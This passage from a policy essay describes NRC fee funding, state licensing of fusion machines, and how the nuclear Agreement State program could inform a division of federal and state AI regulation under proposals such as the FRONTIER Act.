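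The NRC relies on fees too. Fee-based funds supplied $912.3 million of its $980.6 million budget in fiscal year 2025, or 93 percent. When a license moves to a state, its holder stops paying the NRC for it. The NRC saves the cost of inspecting that licensee but still has to write rules and review state programs.

The number of licensees left to share the NRC's fixed costs has fallen sharply. The NRC had about 8,000 materials licenses in 1992, 4,400 in 2007 and roughly 1,800 in 2026, just before Indiana joined, if the states' 16,000 were 90 percent of the total. As an illustration, if the NRC had $10 million a year in fixed costs and charged all of it to these licensees, each license would have carried $1,250 in 1992, about $2,270 in 2007 and about $5,600 in 2026. Taxpayers can cover some of the cost instead, but every state that joins leaves fewer licensees to support the federal program,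 which still has to regulate licensees in the states that haven't joined and serve as a backup for those that have.

Losing these fees is unlikely to threaten the agency as a whole, because more than half of its 2025 budget went to reactor safety, which no state can take over. An agency without a large federally regulated industry to charge would be more vulnerable to such a loss.

### A new technology: fusion machines

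Agreement States can license commercial fusion plants, which produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei rather than splitting heavy ones as existing nuclear plants do. They can do so because the ADVANCE Act of 2024 classified the radioactive material that fusion machines generate as byproduct material. Regulators could instead have treated the machines as reactors, which would have kept them under federal control.

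The NRC proposed a rule for fusion machines on February 26, 2026. The rule would place them under the existing regulations for byproduct material, because the agency considers the hazards of near-term designs closer to those of other licensed uses of byproduct material. Congress used similar reasoning about radioisotopes in 1959.

Tennessee's fusion framework took effect on June 9, 2026, before the NRC had issued its final rule. It was the first state framework written specifically for fusion that follows the federal proposal. The two share their definitions of "fusion machine" and "byproduct material," which the NRC plans to put in Category B, where state rules must be essentially identical to federal ones. The NRC would let states decide what an application must contain. Tennessee asks for a description of the machine, its shielding and access controls, emergency procedures, staff training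 and an inventory of radioactive material. A company whose design does not fit that list can explain another way it would operate safely.

The main difference is environmental review. The NRC's proposal would require an environmental report from most applicants, but federal environmental law does not bind Tennessee when it issues a license, and the state has no equivalent. A developer could face less environmental scrutiny in Tennessee than in a state that the NRC regulates.

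At least one company, Type One Energy, was ready to use the new rules. It had submitted an initial application in January and planned to break ground in November at a former coal plant site in Claxton. In August, the head of Tennessee's radiation control division expected to issue the state's first fusion license that fall. Tennessee's government also tied the timing of the rules to the fusion development it expected near Oak Ridge. The state now both promotes and regulates an industry, as the Atomic Energy Commission once did.

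Massachusetts and Washington had licensed fusion companies even earlier, under their general rules for radioactive materials. Washington's Department of Health licensed Helion in July 2024. Three months earlier, NRC reviewers had found that the state's radiation program was struggling with overdue inspections and a backlog of license applications. A state can thus take on a new technology while it is still behind on its existing work, and the NRC has no separate test of whether a program is ready for fusion.

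Tennessee's early start carries some risk, because the NRC could still change the definitions before it finishes its rule, and the state would then have to revise its own. The commissioners could also reconsider the whole approach. They told their staff to keep monitoring fusion designs, in consultation with the states, and to alert the commissioners if a design posed hazards well beyond those of the machines now planned.

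## What an Agreement State program for AI would have to settle

Writers on AI policy who draw on nuclear law mostly use its rules on reactors and weapons. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argue for central control. In their account, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies commercialize nuclear technology under a single federal regulator. They want similarly clear federal rules for AI because the United States again faces a great-power rival. But in 1959, Congress let states take over much of the regulator's work in hospitals and factories.

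Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, use nuclear power as an example of a field that needs federal expertise. The NRC keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and Fu and Phillips-Robins doubt that most state agencies could do comparable work. They think the case for federal AI rules is strongest for the development of general-purpose models and the extreme risks those models pose. They would leave many uses of AI, in fields such as housing and insurance, to the states. They also warn that a single regulator can become a bottleneck, and note that critics accuse the NRC of slowing innovation more than safety requires. Their example fits reactors better than radioactive materials, which are now regulated mostly by states.

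Congress and the courts divided authority over nuclear power, railroads and electricity gradually, as each technology's problems became clear. Bullock (2025) draws on this history in *AI Federalism* to recommend that Congress preempt only narrow categories of state AI law, match those categories to the federal rules it adopts, and perhaps limit the preemption to two years.

Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* applies the Atomic Energy Act to AI. The Act classifies certain nuclear weapons information from the moment anyone creates it, even if a student works it out from public sources. In 1979 a court stopped a magazine, at least temporarily, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a writer had pieced together from public sources and interviews. Zhang and Henderson think the same rule could cover a model that explains how to build a bomb, and that it might override state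 laws on the same risk. Section 274(k) of the Act preserves some state authority, so their claim that the Act has no savings clause (a provision that preserves state law) is too simple, though a court might not extend that section to weapons secrets.

Bullock, Fu and Phillips-Robins, and Zhang and Henderson don't mention the Agreement State program. The closest general design is conditional preemption, which Rubenstein describes in *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025). Under this design, federal law displaces a state's law unless the state joins a federal program and meets its standards or gets a waiver. Section 274 works roughly this way. But Rubenstein offers only illustrations for AI, such as federal money for state safety testing. The design choices below are therefore inferences from the nuclear program, and none of these writers has proposed them as a plan.

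### What the states and Congress have done so far

The binding AI rules in the United States come from the states and from federal agencies that regulate particular industries, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In July 2025, Congress declined to impose a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, an executive order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and placed conditions on some federal funds.

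California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The laws require these developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Illinois also requires independent audits.

The California, New York and Illinois AI laws all allow for a future federal standard. If a state agency decides that a federal requirement is at least as strict as the state's own, a developer can choose to follow the federal one, but breaking it then also violates state law. This option covers only incident reports in California and New York, while in Illinois it also covers risk plans and audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). These laws have states judge federal rules, whereas under Section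 274 the NRC decides whether a state's program is good enough.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would impose a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but would not pass it as written. He expects courts to read the bar broadly enough to displace a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. He thinks a fair trade would displace only state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, in exchange for strong federal rules on the same subjects.

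The same two representatives introduced something close to that trade on July 23, 2026. Their FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those three areas, as far as they concern catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill covers laws already in force, but the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bar is narrower than the one in the earlier draft, but it has no expiry date.

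The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August one cosponsor was pressing for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). At the end of September AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. By then Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

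The FRONTIER Act gives states a voluntary role. A state attorney general can opt in to receive audit reports and can sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. But the federal government gives up none of its authority, and a federal suit over the same violations puts the state's suit on hold. The bill also sets no test of competence for the attorneys general who opt in. Its closest equivalent to an Agreement State is the independent verification organization, a private company that would assess the largest developers under a federal license. The government would have to revoke the license of any that did the job badly.

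### What stays federal

Two cases show where the choices become difficult. In the first, a hospital uses an AI triage tool, which estimates how urgently each emergency patient needs care. In the second, a frontier developer offers one model to customers in every state.

Congress kept reactors under federal regulation because the possible harm was large and the technical questions were hard. Both reasons apply to training a frontier model, testing it for dangerous abilities and protecting it from theft. David Beier, a former White House domestic policy adviser, suggests a similar division in *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Washington would lead on national security and cybersecurity, while states would keep their authority over data centers and their liability law for fraud and negligence, much the same powers they kept over nuclear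 plants.

Authority over the hospital's tool is harder to divide. If the tool counts as a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a product, and federal law bars states from setting different requirements for it. A state could still regulate the hospital, for example by requiring a nurse to check the tool's scores or by making the hospital stop using the tool after a serious error. The nuclear program has a similar split, since the NRC can license the maker of a radioactive device while a state regulates the hospital that uses it.

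A state rule about how AI is used can in effect regulate how it is developed. Suppose a state bars hospitals from using a triage tool that underrates chest pain in women. The rule concerns use if a hospital can comply by having a nurse recheck those patients, but it regulates development if the only way to comply is for the developer to retrain the model. Bullock expects courts to look at this practical effect. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated.

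A drafter could let a federal agency sort such rules in advance, much as the NRC puts its own requirements into categories. States would then know before passing a law whether courts were likely to uphold it. Nuclear law left most of that sorting to the courts, which were still arguing over legislators' motives 60 years later.

### What a state must prove, and which rules may be stricter

To oversee the hospital tool, a state would need the power to see the tool's records, inspect the hospital and order it to stop using the tool. The state would also need staff who can tell a software fault from a nurse's mistake. State health departments already inspect hospitals, so some would have part of what they need.

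A state would find it much harder to qualify as a regulator of frontier models. Bullock notes that Illinois's audit law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules. Because AI companies pay their own auditors, he expects auditors to compete by being lenient. He blames the state's limited capacity rather than the law's drafting. NRC reviewers questioned Indiana about gaps in its legal authority before approving its program, and a similar review of Illinois's law would probably raise questions too.

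The nuclear program also suggests which AI rules should be identical everywhere. Hospitals in different states should report triage errors in the same format and define serious errors the same way, or nobody could combine their reports. Each state could safely set stricter rules on matters inside the hospital, such as how often staff must check the tool. Rules on training and testing the frontier model would have to be both a minimum and a maximum, because one state's stricter rules would change the model for everyone.

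A federal maximum would stop states from fixing a weak federal rule. A company can satisfy California's law with a vague safety plan, and Bullock gives xAI's as an example. If the federal rule had the same flaw, no state could require a more specific plan. Maryland's checks on license applicants were stricter than the NRC's and exposed a weakness in them, which would have been less likely under a uniform rule.

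### Who reviews the states

The obvious candidate to review state programs is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The Great American AI Act would move it out of the federal standards institute and give it power to write rules. CAISI's staff know frontier models, but reviewing a state's hospital program also requires people who know how emergency departments work. The White House's proposed framework for legislation would use existing agencies rather than create a new one for AI, with the FDA covering health, according to the National Law Review.

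Section 274 lets a state take over regulation of some materials and leave others to the NRC. An AI law could similarly offer separate agreements for hospitals, insurance and other fields, each with its own federal reviewer. The drawback is that several federal agencies would then have different ideas of what counts as an adequate state program.

Reviewers of AI programs would have one advantage over the NRC, because they could give every state the same triage tool with a hidden fault and see which inspectors found it. This would resemble GAO's tests with fictitious companies, but reviewers could repeat it often and cheaply. They could also test the federal regulator the same way.

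Reviews would have to be more frequent than the NRC's, most of which are five or six years apart. When Bullock wrote his 2025 article, ChatGPT had been public for less than three years. The FRONTIER Act has a better rule for its private auditors, who must report within seven days of concluding that new information has undermined an earlier assessment. An AI agreement could similarly require a review when a widely used tool undergoes a major change.

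### What follows failure, and who pays

If a state stopped supervising triage tools properly, a federal agency would need its own rules and inspectors to take over, as the NRC has for nuclear materials. Without them, its threat to end the agreement would not be credible. The agency might more credibly threaten to take over only the approval of new tools, leaving the state to supervise those already in use. Congress could also offer grants through the program and withhold them from a state that supervised poorly. Rubenstein notes that conditions on such grants must be clear, related to the program's purpose and not coercive.

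An emergency involving the frontier model needs a different power, aimed at the developer. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. No state could get the same result alone, because the developer would still serve the other 49 states.

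Money might be easier to find than it was for the NRC, whose materials licensees have dwindled as states joined. The Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI. Suppose Congress charged that sum to five developers instead of taxpayers:

$100 million ÷ 5 = $20 million each per year

The FRONTIER Act's top tier covers companies that spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. The fee would be at most 0.6 percent of that spending. These companies would stay under federal control, so Washington would keep collecting their fees when a state signed an agreement.

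State programs for hospitals would have a weaker source of income. A fee large enough to pay for skilled inspectors might discourage a small rural hospital from using a tool that helps its patients. States could charge by the size of the hospital, or charge the companies that sell the tools. Either way, states would compete for technical staff with employers that pay far more. The nuclear program shows that a small office can fail quickly when two or three people leave.

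### Objections

Unlike a radioactive source in a hospital, an AI model is used across state lines. An article in Lawfare, a legal website, notes that labs don't train separate versions of their leading models for each state. Thierer told Congress in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." Fu and Phillips-Robins reply that one state's unusual rule justifies federal action only if the rule is bad and likely to become the national standard. Rubenstein adds that a state's rule can benefit people elsewhere and show companies what requirements they can accept.

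These replies weaken the case for rushing to preempt state law, but training is still not a local activity. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep oversight of frontier models federal, though it has little bearing on whether a nurse in one emergency department should check a tool's scores. Both levels of oversight are needed when a triage tool runs on a frontier model and the developer updates that model. The first sign of trouble might be a few bad scores in one hospital, so the state would have to report them quickly to a federal office that could warn other hospitals.

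Frontier developers are also few. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the FRONTIER Act focuses on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Nuclear materials have thousands of users across the country, and a local inspector can reach them more easily. Forty state offices inspecting the same five developers would mostly duplicate each other's work. The best argument for some state role is that a second enforcer can act when the first is unwilling. Rubenstein sees this as a check on an agency that has grown too close to its industry. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could be that second enforcer without 40 inspection programs.

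The objection that AI has no settled measures of safety is harder to answer. A state can copy a federal radiation dose limit and check compliance with an instrument. The FRONTIER Act's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and each auditor would propose its own methods for judging that. Two competent auditors could disagree about the same model, and a federal reviewer would have no firm basis for calling a state's judgment inadequate.

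A triage tool is easier to measure, because the hospital eventually learns which patients were in danger. If a hospital sees 100 such patients a year, a tool that misses 3 percent of them would miss about three, and one that misses 6 percent would miss about six. Chance could easily explain that difference. Across 50 similar hospitals, the totals would be about 150 and 300, and a state that collected the reports could see that the second tool was worse. States could therefore do useful work on triage tools before anyone agrees on how to measure catastrophic risk.

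The last objection is that Washington must have a program before it can hand one over to the states. In 1959 a federal agency already licensed radioactive materials, but there is no comparable federal licensing program for hospitals' use of AI. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal program for frontier developers, but overseeing them is the part of AI oversight with the strongest case for staying federal.

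States already have broad authority to protect patients. To copy Section 274 closely, Congress would first have to take away some of that authority and then offer to return it with conditions. It would also need to write federal rules for hospitals. Rubenstein argues that Congress can't forbid states to regulate AI while leaving private conduct unregulated, citing *Murphy v. NCAA*, the 2018 Supreme Court decision that struck down a federal ban on state-authorized sports betting.

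Few governors would welcome a federal offer to return authority over AI that their states held before Congress displaced it. They might accept federal training, a shared database of AI errors, and an assurance that other states would recognize their approvals. Congress could offer these without displacing any state law, but the federal government would then have little to take back from a state that regulated AI badly.
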